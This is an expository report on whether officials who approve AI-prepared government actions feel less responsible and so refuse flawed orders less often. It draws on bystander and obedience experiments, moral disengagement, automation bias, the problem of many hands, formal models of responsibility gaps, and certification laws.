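# Diffusion of responsibility when officials approve AI-prepared government actions

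## What an approving official does, and why responsibility matters for refusal

Felt responsibility is a person's sense that an outcome is theirs to answer for. It weakens when others share in an action or could act instead, an effect called diffusion of responsibility. Psychologists first studied the effect in bystanders to emergencies, but it also matters in government, where an order usually passes through several people before it reaches anyone outside government. AI and other automated systems now produce much of the content of orders, legal memos, case decisions and target lists (AI-prepared actions), which an official then approves. This report calls that official the approver, meaning the person whose sign-off an action needs before it takes effect.

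Officials have sometimes refused to sign off because they felt responsible for the consequences. An official who approves an action prepared by AI may not feel the same responsibility. Using AI to prepare government decisions could become more common. The US federal inventory listed 3,611 AI use cases in April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, though that count includes all uses of AI, not only preparing decisions.

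Suppose a benefits agency plans to stop payments to 4,000 people who it believes no longer qualify. In the five-official version, an analyst drafts the order and lists the names, a caseworker checks the names against the files, a lawyer clears the order, a director signs it, and a payments officer carries it out. In the AI-prepared version, a system picks the names, writes the reasons and the letters, and sets up the payment changes. The director opens the file and approves it, and the payments stop overnight. In both versions, the list includes several hundred people by mistake who still qualify, and somebody could catch the error and refuse to go ahead.

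### What a refusal does to an order

A superior can usually overrule or replace an official who refuses to sign, so a refusal rarely stops an order for good, but it does delay it. While the director holds out, 4,000 people keep receiving their money, and their lawyers can ask a court to block the order before it takes effect. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) raises the concern that AI could remove this delay by letting the executive act faster than courts can intervene. Injured people would then have to rely on remedies after the fact, which are harder to win.

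Officials can delay an action without refusing to carry it out. Ingber (2018), in *Bureaucratic Resistance and the National Security State*, defines bureaucratic resistance as any action or inaction inside the executive branch that hinders its movement. Most of what she counts is ordinary work, such as asking questions, looking for missing information, disagreeing in meetings and writing memos against a proposal. Resignations and leaks are exceptions. The caseworker who sends the list back with a query about forty of the names is resisting in Ingber's sense, perhaps without thinking of it that way. Automating the caseworker's job removes that query as well as any refusal.

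If an official refuses, a superior who still wants the order must find someone else to sign it. Sometimes this is easy, as when President Trump dismissed the acting attorney general, Sally Yates, for refusing to defend his 2017 travel ban. Even so, the replacement probably knows that a colleague refused, and why, and so can't claim to have been unaware of the objection. The superior has also had to insist, which ties them more closely to the order than saying nothing would have.

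The refusal also leaves a record. Britain has a formal procedure for this in public spending, set out in HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*. Each department has an accounting officer, normally its most senior civil servant, who answers personally for how it uses public funds. If a minister's proposal is irregular, improper, poor value or unworkable, and nobody can change it to meet the required standards, the accounting officer must ask the minister for a written direction to go ahead. The officer must then follow the direction "without further ado" and send the papers to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee and the state auditor. Since 2011 the government's default has been to publish these directions, according to its *Ministerial Directions* page.

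An official who acts under a ministerial direction has not quite refused, because the official still does what the minister wanted. According to the Institute for Government, a British think tank, the direction makes the minister accountable for the decision in place of the official, and ministers who receive a warning normally choose another option. However, a direction cannot make an unlawful act lawful, and it gives no protection if a court finds against the department. Ministers issued 19 directions in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, against an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade. Directions may usually be rare because warnings work, or because officials seldom object.

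Refusal is not good in itself. The agency's list might be entirely correct, and a director who blocks it out of dislike for the policy is obstructing an elected government. Ingber describes two camps in the American debate, one that fears an unaccountable "deep state" and one that welcomes officials as a check on the president. She leans towards the second, but thinks that both overestimate what officials can do in practice, and that internal resistance cannot replace courts and legislatures. Officials may also resist administrations of either party. Nou's *Bureaucratic Resistance from Below*, a catalogue of officials' tactics published after the 2016 election, includes immigration agents who sued over the Obama administration's orders.

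The concern about AI preparation assumes only that the possibility of refusal restrains some bad orders. O'Keefe and colleagues list the reasons human subordinates have to resist: the law protects them from dismissal if they refuse to break it, a later administration may prosecute them, and they have their own moral and social commitments. They expect AI systems to have none of these incentives unless the law requires otherwise. If they are right, then when AI prepares the benefits order, only the director has these reasons to resist it.

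### Four meanings of responsibility

Calling the director "responsible" for the benefits order can mean at least four things, and people arguing about human sign-off often switch between these meanings.

Felt responsibility is the director's own sense of being responsible, whereas blame comes from other people, such as the claimants, a newspaper, an inquiry, or a minister who needs somebody to dismiss. The two often occur together, but not always. An inquiry may blame a director who approved the file with little thought, and may overlook the analyst who has felt sick about it for months.

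Moral responsibility concerns whether a person would deserve blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* treats it as a question about a person's relation to their own actions and the results, and distinguishes it from having duties in a role and from merely causing something. On the usual view, a person is responsible for an outcome only if they contributed to it, had some control over what they did, and knew enough about it. The payments officer's keystroke stops the money, but the officer has a good defence if they had no way of knowing about the errors.

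The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a dispute over how much a person must know to be responsible for an act. Philosophers ask whether the person must have been aware that the act was wrong, all things considered, or whether it could be enough that the person believed the act had the features that made it wrong, or merely had the capacity to become aware of those features. If blame requires awareness, a director who never suspected the several hundred mistakes escapes it. If the capacity for awareness is enough, the director's blame depends on whether a careful reader could have found the mistakes in the file, and so partly on the file's design.

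An official's legal liability for a signature depends on the statute. Under title 31 of the U.S. Code, a federal official who certifies a payment voucher is responsible for its facts, its arithmetic and the legality of the payment, and may have to repay money that goes out wrongly because of an inaccurate certificate. According to U.S. Treasury training material, the government may relieve the official of that debt. One ground for relief is that the official relied on official records, exercised due diligence, did not know of the error and could not reasonably have been expected to find it. Knowledge therefore matters here too, but the official is liable by default and has to argue for relief. The provision protects the Treasury's money against payments that should not have gone out, and would not help claimants whose payments stopped by mistake.

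Of the four, felt responsibility is most directly connected to refusal, because it can influence the director at the moment of decision. Blame and liability come later, if at all, and affect the decision only to the extent that the director expects them.

### The seizure experiment

The classic demonstration of diffusion is Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They had in mind the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which, according to a newspaper account, 38 witnesses had watched without helping. The account later turned out to be wrong, but that does not affect the experiment. They suggested that each witness had held back because others were there, not out of callousness.

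Darley and Latané brought 72 students, most of them women, to a laboratory at New York University, one at a time. Each student sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom about the strains of college life with what seemed to be other students but were actually recordings. One recorded student mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn, he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and went quiet. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the participant could neither consult the others nor find out whether anyone had gone for help. The experimenter had said that he would not be listening. They varied how many other people the participant believed could hear, and timed how long the participant took to leave the room and report the seizure, stopping after six minutes.

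| Other bystanders the participant believed were listening | Participants | Reported before the seizure ended | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every participant who believed she was the only listener eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who believed four others were listening. The groups were small, but the differences were large. Many of those who didn't report it had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, so they did not seem indifferent. Darley and Latané thought these participants were still torn over whether to help when time ran out, and had never decided against it.

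It is less clear that the experiment shows a loss of felt responsibility. Darley and Latané claim this in their abstract, but they measured how quickly participants responded and inferred the feeling. When asked afterwards, participants in the larger groups said that they had known others were present but that this had made no difference to them. Their answers do not support the inference, though people may well be wrong about their own motives. Darley and Latané also offer explanations that do not involve felt responsibility. Bystanders in a group share any blame for doing nothing, so each has less to fear, and each may assume that somebody else is already helping.

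All of these have counterparts when five officials must approve the benefits order. The lawyer may feel only partly responsible for it, may expect any inquiry to target the director, or may assume that the caseworker has checked the names. Better information about what the caseworker did would solve only the last of these problems. Even if each official feels less responsible than a lone approver would, all five must still approve the order.

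The analogy with officials has limits. The students had no assigned role in the emergency and the harm came from doing nothing, whereas the director has a defined job and a name on the form, and does harm by acting. The students also believed that the other listeners were people who could have gone for help. An AI system that prepared the file cannot share guilt or answer to an inquiry in any ordinary sense, but an approver might still treat it as if it had taken on part of the decision.

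### Three steps to a refusal

Latané and Darley later divided helping into a sequence of steps, which EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* summarises. Before helping, a bystander has to notice the event, interpret it as an emergency and decide that they are responsible for acting. Refusing to sign involves similar steps. The official must notice that something is wrong, feel answerable for it, and be willing to accept the consequences of saying no.

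Even a conscientious official can fail to notice errors. The director in the AI-prepared version sees 4,000 names with a plausible reason beside each, and the mistakes look like the correct entries. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants, makes this worse. It can lead officials to follow wrong advice or miss what the machine did not flag. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) warns that laws requiring a human in the loop, a person who must take part before a system's decision takes effect, could end in rubber-stamping. A director who cannot see the errors and one who does not care about them look the same from outside. The two failings need different remedies, but they are not wholly separate, since someone who expects to answer for a list will probably read it more closely.

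The evidence linking felt responsibility to disobedience comes mostly from laboratory studies of volunteers, not officials. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021), volunteers were ordered to give another person a real, mildly painful electric shock, sometimes for a little money. Those who felt more responsible disobeyed more often. This is only a correlation, and refusing an order may itself change how people describe their feelings. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (2023) gives stronger evidence of a causal effect. Participants whom an experimenter told to destroy bugs obeyed less when the instructions stressed that the decision was their own. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a teaching resource, reports that Burger, Girgis and Manning (2011) reached a similar conclusion about studies modelled on Stanley Milgram's,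 in which an experimenter presses people to shock a stranger. They concluded that a sense of personal responsibility played a crucial part in the decision to resist.

Researchers often approach felt responsibility through a simpler feeling, the sense of agency, which is the experience of causing an outcome through one's own action. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a review of the field, treats control as central to this sense. Feeling agency is not the same as feeling responsible. To borrow an example from *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, a soldier in a firing squad knows that he pulled the trigger even if he doubts that his rifle held a live round, but how responsible he feels for the death is a separate question.

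People disagree about AI-prepared actions mainly over this middle step, how responsible the approver feels. One view is that machine preparation weakens this feeling because the approver does so little of the work. Another is that requiring a single signature strengthens it because the approver has no colleague to share the responsibility with. A third is that the feeling depends on who would suffer the blame if the order went wrong. Any of these views could be right about the feeling and still lead to wrong predictions of how often approvers refuse, because an approver may not notice a problem or may find the consequences of refusing too severe.

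Nou reports that officials who resisted their superiors faced sanctions, demotion or transfer, and that some lost their superiors' confidence and were left out of later decisions. Legal protection against dismissal does not prevent much of this. *A novel experimental approach* points out that people who believe an act is wrong do not necessarily refuse to do it, especially when the order is lawful. A director may find the several hundred mistakes, feel fully responsible for them, and still approve the file because the last person who sent one back was transferred to another department.

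## The view that machine preparation weakens felt responsibility

Mary Cummings, then an assistant professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, gave this view one of its main terms, the moral buffer. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warned designers of weapons and medical software that a computer interface can let people distance themselves morally from what they do with it. Even a commander or doctor with ordinary scruples might authorise a death through such an interface without feeling that the decision was fully theirs, and so without giving it enough thought.

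### How an interface becomes a buffer

Physical distance accounts for part of the effect. When Cummings wrote, the US military had recently used missiles with a range of over 1,000 miles in Iraq, and was developing versions that a commander could redirect in flight within minutes. Strikes with older versions took months to plan, and the missiles could not change course after launch. She feared that commanders would choose new targets without the careful thought given to earlier strikes. She also cites the military historian Dave Grossman, who found a significant number of refusals to fire in hand-to-hand combat and virtually none at long range. However, soldiers who fire from long range also differ from infantry in their training and in the danger they face.

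Design details can add to the distance users feel from their actions. One military mission-planning tool had a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature. Its users were planning strikes that would kill people, and Cummings thought the dog could make the work feel more detached, like a video game.

Cummings argues that the buffer grows when users see the computer as a legitimate authority. People readily treat machines as agents. Airline pilots ask of their flight automation, "Why did it do that?", and 29 computer science students in an interview study tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. Cummings considers it likely that users who see a machine as a decision-maker hand some responsibility to it, much as members of a group do with one another, and she calls for more research on this.

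Cummings's medical example is APACHE, a hospital scoring system that helps doctors judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers intended it only as a consultation tool. But its recommendations had been consistently accurate, so overworked staff might come to treat them as the default and then tell themselves that the computer had ended a patient's life support. Cummings describes this as a risk and gives no case of it happening.

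Cummings argues that two military disasters raise questions of responsibility as well as usability, but they are weaker evidence than they look because neither shows that anyone felt less responsible. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard, partly because they thought it was descending towards them when it was climbing. Their display did not show the rate of climb, so they had to work it out by hand during combat. In the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot missile crews shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The Vincennes crew had a false belief about the airliner, and the Patriot operators had little time to form any judgment.

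### Milgram's variations

Cummings draws evidence about distance from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, run at Yale in 1961 and 1962. A volunteer acted as "teacher" and gave a "learner" what seemed to be electric shocks for wrong answers, rising in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. When the volunteer hesitated, an experimenter told them to go on. Milgram ran 23 versions, and Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the results against his original data sheets. Each version below had 40 participants.

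| Version | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, does not cry out | 26 |
| Learner in another room, cries out | 25 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 |
| Participant reads the questions while someone else gives the shocks | 37 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to continue | 4 |
| Experimenter leaves and recorded instructions take his place | 15 |
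| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 |

In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell as the learner came closer. When the learner was in the same room, 60% of participants refused, and when they had to hold his hand down, 70% did. Cummings slightly overstates the effect by reporting that 70% refused once they could see him, but the error does not affect her argument. Milgram suggested that people who hurt someone out of sight know about the suffering only in the abstract and can put the victim out of mind.

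In the version most like office work, participants only read out the questions, and nearly all of them stayed to the end. According to Milgram's *The Perils of Obedience*, they excused themselves by saying that the responsibility belonged to the man who pulled the switch. Milgram concluded that responsibility is easy to ignore for someone who is "only an intermediate link in a chain of actions." These participants had also watched a fellow teacher give the shocks, which may have made continuing seem normal. That probably explains only part of the result, since only 29 of 40 participants continued in another version where two fellow teachers actively urged them to.

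Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 of the versions, with 740 participants, and found that the learner's distance and the indirectness of the participant's role each predicted obedience after accounting for other differences between the versions. The finding on indirectness comes from a single version. The researchers also warn that many participants seem to have doubted that the shocks were real, and that the experimenter often departed from his script. These problems matter most if some versions were harder to believe than others, as Milgram's notes suggest.

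An approver's role is not quite the same as the question-reader's. In the benefits agency, the analyst who drafts the list corresponds to the question-reader, while the director is closer to the person at the switch, because the payments stop only when the director approves. Cummings's view applies only if the director still feels like an intermediate link between a system that chose the names and a system that will stop the money. Milgram's results make that feeling plausible, but he did not test anyone in the director's position.

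### Displacement and diffusion

Cummings also draws on the psychologist Albert Bandura, who studied how people with normal moral standards do harm without condemning themselves. Bandura (2002), in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, calls the ways they do this mechanisms of moral disengagement. The mechanisms include giving the act a worthy purpose, using bland words for it, ignoring its effects and dehumanising its victims. Two others concern responsibility directly.

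Displacement means treating an authority as the real source of one's action. In one of Milgram's sessions, a man he calls Fred Prozi objected after giving a 180-volt shock and asked who would take responsibility if anything happened to the learner. The experimenter said he would, and Prozi went on to 450 volts. Gretchen Brandt, a medical technician, stopped at 210 volts and said repeatedly that she did not want to be responsible for any harm to the learner.

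*Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) argues that responsibility can become diffuse when a job is divided into parts that look harmless or when a group makes the decision. It describes an experiment in which supervisors could punish poor performance with what they believed were electric shocks. They punished more harshly when a group set the level jointly than when each person set it alone.

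A machine could weaken felt responsibility through either mechanism. If approvers displace responsibility onto the system, the effect should grow with its reputation for expertise. If they share responsibility with it as they would with a colleague, the effect should depend more on how much of the work it did. Displacement is harder to argue for, because the experimenter told Prozi that he accepted responsibility, which software cannot meaningfully do. The approver would have to treat the system as an authority without that assurance.

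Bandura also distinguishes duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions. A director may feel very responsible for clearing the day's files on time, yet hardly think of the claimants. Citing an experiment by Tilker, Bandura adds that even a strong sense of responsibility restrains people only weakly when they do not see the harm they cause. If so, distance from that harm could lead officials to refuse fewer actions without reducing their felt responsibility.

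### The argument applied to an approver

In the AI-prepared version of the benefits order, the director never meets the claimants or sees what happens to them when the money stops. The director is as removed from them as Milgram's participants were from the person in the separate room, but does not hear the cries that those participants heard.

The system has also made the choices, so the director sees one finished proposal. In Milgram's experiments, participants who chose the voltage themselves gave much weaker shocks than those under orders. Their shocks averaged under 60 volts, and only one participant reached the top of the scale. The comparison is imperfect because an AI system usually recommends an action rather than ordering it.

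The system also seems expert. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues in which players judged whether a partner would cooperate and then received advice. Among players who had thought their partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% chose to cooperate without advice, and 44% did with advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice labelled as coming from a human expert made no significant difference.

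The director only has to click to approve the finished file. Milgram thought that people feel responsible for an action only if they sense that it came from themselves, and a click may not give the director much of that sense. Experiments on the sense of agency test this more directly.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the machine has authority. When Milgram's experimenter left the room and recorded instructions took his place, 15 of 40 participants obeyed fully, compared with 25 when he was present. Milgram thought people kept going partly because they feared seeming rude to the experimenter, a fear that doesn't apply to software. People also sometimes distrust algorithms too much, especially after seeing them make mistakes. So the director might find it easier to reject a machine's list than a colleague's. A defender of the view can answer that the pressure comes from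 the minister who wants the savings, and that the machine only makes it easier to give in.

### Deference as a failure of duty

Philosophers have made a related argument that does not depend on what the approver feels. Jovchevski and colleagues define epistemic deference as treating another agent's judgment as more credible than one's own only because it comes from that agent. They are concerned with what they call strong automation bias, in which people follow a system's recommendation despite having seen evidence against it. They distinguish this from merely failing to check.

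Jovchevski and colleagues start from a common objection to autonomous weapons, that a machine cannot appreciate the worth of a human life and so should not decide to end one. Keeping a human in the process is meant to answer that objection, but they argue that it does so only if the human exercises moral judgment, which includes being able to justify the decision with reasons about the particular case. An approver who saw signs of a mistake but approved the decision because the system is usually right has given a reason about the system, not about the person harmed. They consider such an error morally worse than the same error by a fully autonomous system, because the human was there to prevent it.

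They accept that deferring to a system can be rational when it clearly outperforms people and nobody could check its work in a reasonable time. But deferring might then also seem sensible for approvers who have little confidence in their own judgment, since they would be trusting a better judge. They reply with the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant is probably creditworthy but isn't confident, and who knows that the scoring system learned from data with too few gig workers like the applicant. The officer has a specific reason to doubt the system in this case, and its good record elsewhere does not remove that reason.

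The argument could be correct even if the psychological view is wrong. A director might feel fully responsible for the benefits order without having judged the cases. And even if approvers ought to exercise their own judgment, it does not follow that machine preparation makes them feel less responsible.

### What would count against the view

If the psychological view is right, officials who approve AI-prepared actions should feel less responsible for the results than officials who prepare the same work themselves, and they should refuse less often.

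A fair test would give both groups the same decision, with the same errors and stakes. Counting refusals before and after an agency adopts AI would not be enough, because refusals might fall if the new files contained fewer mistakes or if approvers stopped noticing mistakes. The test would also need a third group that approves files prepared by human staff. If that group felt no more responsible than the people approving machine-prepared files, the cause would be the approver's distance from the work rather than the use of a machine.

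### Paper files and human staff

That possibility is the main objection to the view. Officials signed things they had not prepared long before computers, and the psychology behind the moral buffer comes largely from studies of people obeying people. Milgram's example of distance was Adolf Eichmann, who helped organise the Holocaust and "had only to sit at a desk and shuffle papers." Bandura thought that moral disengagement was easiest for intermediaries in a hierarchy, who neither make the decision nor carry it out. The five-official version of the benefits order has several people in roughly that position. Replacing four of the five officials with software might leave the director no more distant from the claimants, and with fewer colleagues to share the responsibility.

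Defenders of the view reply that machine preparation adds speed, volume and an appearance of neutrality. The retargetable missiles, for example, cut months of planning to minutes. Volume matters because repetition dulls the conscience. Bandura describes a prison guard who strapped down the legs of condemned men at 126 executions. At first he thought about it when he got home, but eventually it became "just another job." A system can prepare 4,000 terminations night after night. But a large enough human staff could also overwhelm a director with files, and haste may be harmful mainly because it leaves no time to read them.

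Apparent neutrality is more specific to machines. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which 84 students judged identical reasoning more objective and rational when they thought it came from an expert system rather than a human adviser. They add that some organisations require officials to justify any departure from a system's output at length, which makes accepting the output the default. The director knows that the analyst has a career and opinions, and may read the analyst's list with that in mind. The director may be less suspicious of the machine's list, even if it reflects its builders' choices.

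The objection also overlooks that human staff, besides providing distance, can set an example by refusing. When two fellow teachers refused to continue, 36 of Milgram's 40 participants refused as well, the largest effect of any change he made to the social setting while the experimenter was still giving orders. A caseworker who sends back forty names sets a similar but milder example for the director. If software prepares the whole file, no colleague refuses first, and the director may refuse less often while feeling just as responsible.

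## The view that one named approver carries more responsibility than many officials

Colleagues make it easier to refuse an order if they object, but their silence can make it easier to approve. In the five-official version of the benefits order, the director can assume that the caseworker checked the names and the lawyer checked the law. If software replaces those officials, the director has no colleague to pass responsibility to. On this view, a lone approver should feel more responsible than any of the five officials did and should look harder for reasons to refuse.

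Alexander Hamilton made a famous early version of this argument about the US presidency. In *The Federalist 70* (1788), written to persuade New Yorkers to ratify a constitution with a single president, he argued against dividing the office between equals or making its holder depend on a council. One of his weightiest objections was that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults, and destroy responsibility."

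Hamilton meant responsibility to other people, through public censure or legal punishment. He thought censure mattered more, because officials lose the public's trust more often than they break the law. Both require people to know who was at fault. When several people share power, they accuse one another, and a governor with a council can always claim "I was overruled by my council." New York's governor shared power with a council only when appointing officials. After some scandalous appointments, the governor blamed the council's members and they blamed his nominations. Hamilton expected a lone executive to be "more narrowly watched and more readily suspected."

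Hamilton's argument is about blame, so it supports a claim about felt responsibility only if approvers expect to be blamed and care about it. He also wanted a single executive because one person acts faster than several, and he saw no benefit in disagreement within the executive once it had settled on a measure. He would have seen the delay caused by a refusal as a drawback, so anyone who uses his argument about blame to defend refusals leaves out his case for speed.

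### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) gave Hamilton's difficulty its modern name, the problem of many hands. The problem is that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) adds that officials in this position are also less likely to see their own responsibility. That is close to a claim about felt responsibility, but he offers no experimental evidence for it.

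One of Thompson's examples is the commission that Congress set up to investigate the attacks of September 11, 2001. Its members chose not to blame individuals, and a co-chair later said that a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart. They reported that "information was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it. Thompson objects that reformers could not tell from this which jobs to redesign.

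Thompson rejects two common ways of assigning responsibility in such cases. The hierarchical approach holds the person at the top responsible for everything below. But leaders do not fully control their subordinates, and a leader who publicly "takes responsibility" usually suffers little. The announcement also often cuts short the search for those at fault. The collective approach blames the whole organisation, or everyone in it equally. This treats a lawyer who objected to the benefits order the same as one who approved it without scrutiny, and individual members still bear many of the consequences.

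Thompson's alternative is personal responsibility, under which officials are responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. His *Designing Responsibility* (2017) explains how to apply this to large organisations, mostly by examining excuses.

"If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is often true in government, but if it excuses the director, it also excuses every possible replacement, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, supposing nobody else had been ready to do the same. He accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. To be responsible, the director need not have foreseen which names were wrong, only that mistakes of that kind were likely. Thompson thinks officials who say "I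 had no choice" usually mean that they disliked their options.

Thompson's account only partly supports the single-approver view. He agrees that many hands obscure responsibility, but he thinks a careful inquiry can still identify individuals who are responsible, some more than others, so an agency would not have to cut five officials to one. He proposes appointing overseers to watch for flaws in how an organisation works, which he admits means "more hands" with more precisely defined duties.

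### Gaps and diffusion in formal terms

Computer scientists have made part of this argument precise, starting from the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. They take the wording from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who stated the principle to argue against it.

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, study decisions in which people act in turn and know what the others have already done. They count a person as responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the way to it, that person had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did. Diffusion occurs when two or more people are responsible for the same outcome. Diffusion in this formal sense depends on what each person had the power to do, and does not imply that anyone feels less responsible. In *Responsibility Gap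 in Collective Decision Making* (2025), they define a gap as an outcome for which no single person is responsible.

Suppose only two officials handle the benefits order. The lawyer decides first and can block it. If the lawyer clears it, the director approves or refuses it.

| What the officials do | Result | Who could have guaranteed the opposite result |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer clears, director approves | Payments stop | Lawyer and director (diffusion) |
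| Lawyer clears, director refuses | Payments continue | Director |
| Lawyer blocks | Payments continue | Nobody (gap) |

In the first case, either official could have kept the payments going by saying no. In the last case, the lawyer could not have guaranteed that payments would stop, because the director might have refused. The director never had a decision to make. Without the lawyer, the director is responsible for either result, so responsibility is no longer diffused and the gap disappears.

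Naumov and Tao's theorems generalise the example. They call someone a dictator at some point in the process if that person can secure any of the possible outcomes from there, whatever the others do. In an elected dictatorship, every possible course of events passes through a point where somebody has this power. The theorems are as follows:

- When people act in turn with full information, any arrangement without diffusion is an elected dictatorship.
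- If only two people are involved, one of them must be a dictator from the start.
- For yes-or-no decisions with full information, an arrangement has no gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. This holds even if people act simultaneously, but fails once there is a third possible outcome.

These results are the best formal support for the single-approver view. The agency could keep its lawyer and still avoid both problems by letting the director overrule the lawyer's approvals and objections, but the lawyer would then be only an adviser. However, giving one person or body the final say does not always make them solely responsible. Congress has the final say on a vetoed bill because it can override the veto or let the bill die. If it lets the bill die, Congress and the president are both responsible, because either could have made the bill law.

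The theorems do not show that diffusion is worth eliminating. To launch a Minuteman II nuclear missile, the president must give the order and two officers must turn keys 12 feet apart at the same moment. All three are responsible for a launch in Naumov and Tao's sense, because any of them could have prevented it. Removing the diffusion would mean taking away someone's power to stop the missile, which people who fear a wrongful launch would want to keep.

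In the seizure experiment, students in the largest groups had a 31% chance of reporting the seizure in time. If five real listeners each had that chance, independently of one another, at least one would report it in time 84% of the time. That is almost exactly the rate for students who thought they were alone, so the victim would be about as safe either way. Likewise, the greater responsibility felt by a lone approver may only make up for losing four other officials' chances to refuse. Real officials are not independent, though, since a lawyer who trusts the caseworker may not repeat the check.

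Several people can also contribute without sharing responsibility, if the last of them can correct the outcome. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, imagine a dance team of two men and one woman that must present a woman and a man in matching colours. Each dancer picks a costume in turn. If the woman picks last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a failure. An approver who can see and correct everything in a file is in a similar position.

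Jiang and Naumov also show that checking an arrangement for these flaws is hard. They consider only responsibility for bad outcomes, among people who each act once in a fixed order. Deciding whether an arrangement is free of diffusion is Π₂-complete, and deciding whether it is free of gaps is Π₃-complete. Π₂ problems ask whether, for every choice of one set of values, some choice of a second set makes a formula true. Π₃ problems add a third set, for which every choice must work. Deciding whether an arrangement is free of both flaws is only Π₂-complete. No method can solve all such problems efficiently unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. An agency can check a process with two officials by listing the possibilities in a table, but could easily misjudge one with dozens of contributors.

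### What a certificate adds

An approval may record only that an official agreed. A certification is a signed statement by a named person that something is true, lawful or has been checked. Two American laws show how certification can make a signature mean more than agreement.

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to personally sign every written motion and similar paper filed in a federal civil case. A litigant without a lawyer must sign instead. Whoever presents the paper certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, it has no improper purpose, its legal arguments are not frivolous, and its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after further investigation. A judge can penalise violations, for example with a fine.

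The Supreme Court came close to the single-approver view in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989). It held that judges could penalise only the lawyer who signed a court filing, not the lawyer's firm. Justice Scalia reasoned that a signer could not leave the checking to a trusted subordinate or partner, because the signature meant the signer had applied their own judgment. A 1993 amendment reversed the result, and firms now normally share responsibility for their lawyers' violations.

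The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer each to certify its annual and quarterly reports. They state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. They also accept responsibility for internal controls that bring important information to their attention, which makes it harder to claim that nobody told them. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the violation is wilful.

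A certificate addresses several difficulties that Hamilton and Thompson describe. The public can see from the name whom to ask. The wording prevents signers from claiming later that they had checked something narrower, and the penalty gives them a reason to care before they sign. The wording may also make it easier for officials to refuse to sign. A director who must certify that somebody compared every name with the claimant's file can decline because nobody did, without attacking the minister's policy.

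Neither law, however, makes one person solely responsible. Sarbanes-Oxley requires two signatures, and executives commonly ask the managers below them to sign internal certificates before they sign their own. A director who feared a penalty might do the same, rebuilding the chain of officials that the software had replaced.

### The people behind the software

Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, complains that philosophers portray an official facing a moral dilemma as someone who gathers information and carries out decisions alone. Using AI to prepare an action brings in new contributors, even if only one official approves it. In the benefits agency, a contractor built the system, another department supplied the income records, and a policy team wrote the instructions that define who no longer qualifies. If the list is wrong, the contractor can blame the records, the other department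 can say it never meant them for this use, and everyone can point out that the director approved the result.

These people have less opportunity to refuse than the officials they replace. The caseworker saw forty doubtful names and could send them back, but the policy team wrote its instructions once, perhaps years earlier, and may never see an order. By Thompson's criteria, they may still be partly responsible if they should have expected such mistakes.

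Under the formal account, too, more than one party is responsible. Suppose the director can only approve or reject names on the list. The contractor could have kept a claimant's payments going by building a system that left her off the list, and the director could have done so by rejecting her name. If her payments stop, the contractor has taken the lawyer's place in the table, and there is diffusion again. Jiang and Naumov suggest that responsibility for what AI systems do should, for now, probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. That might be fairer to the director, but it would mean giving up the claim that only one person remains responsible.

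A single approver's responsibility also does not extend to what the system leaves out. Jiang and Naumov give the example of American states where a prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. The board decides first, and the governor cannot overrule a refusal. Neither could have guaranteed clemency, so there is a gap in responsibility. If software draws up a list of families due an emergency payment and omits one by mistake, the director is in the governor's position, because the family's name never reaches the director.

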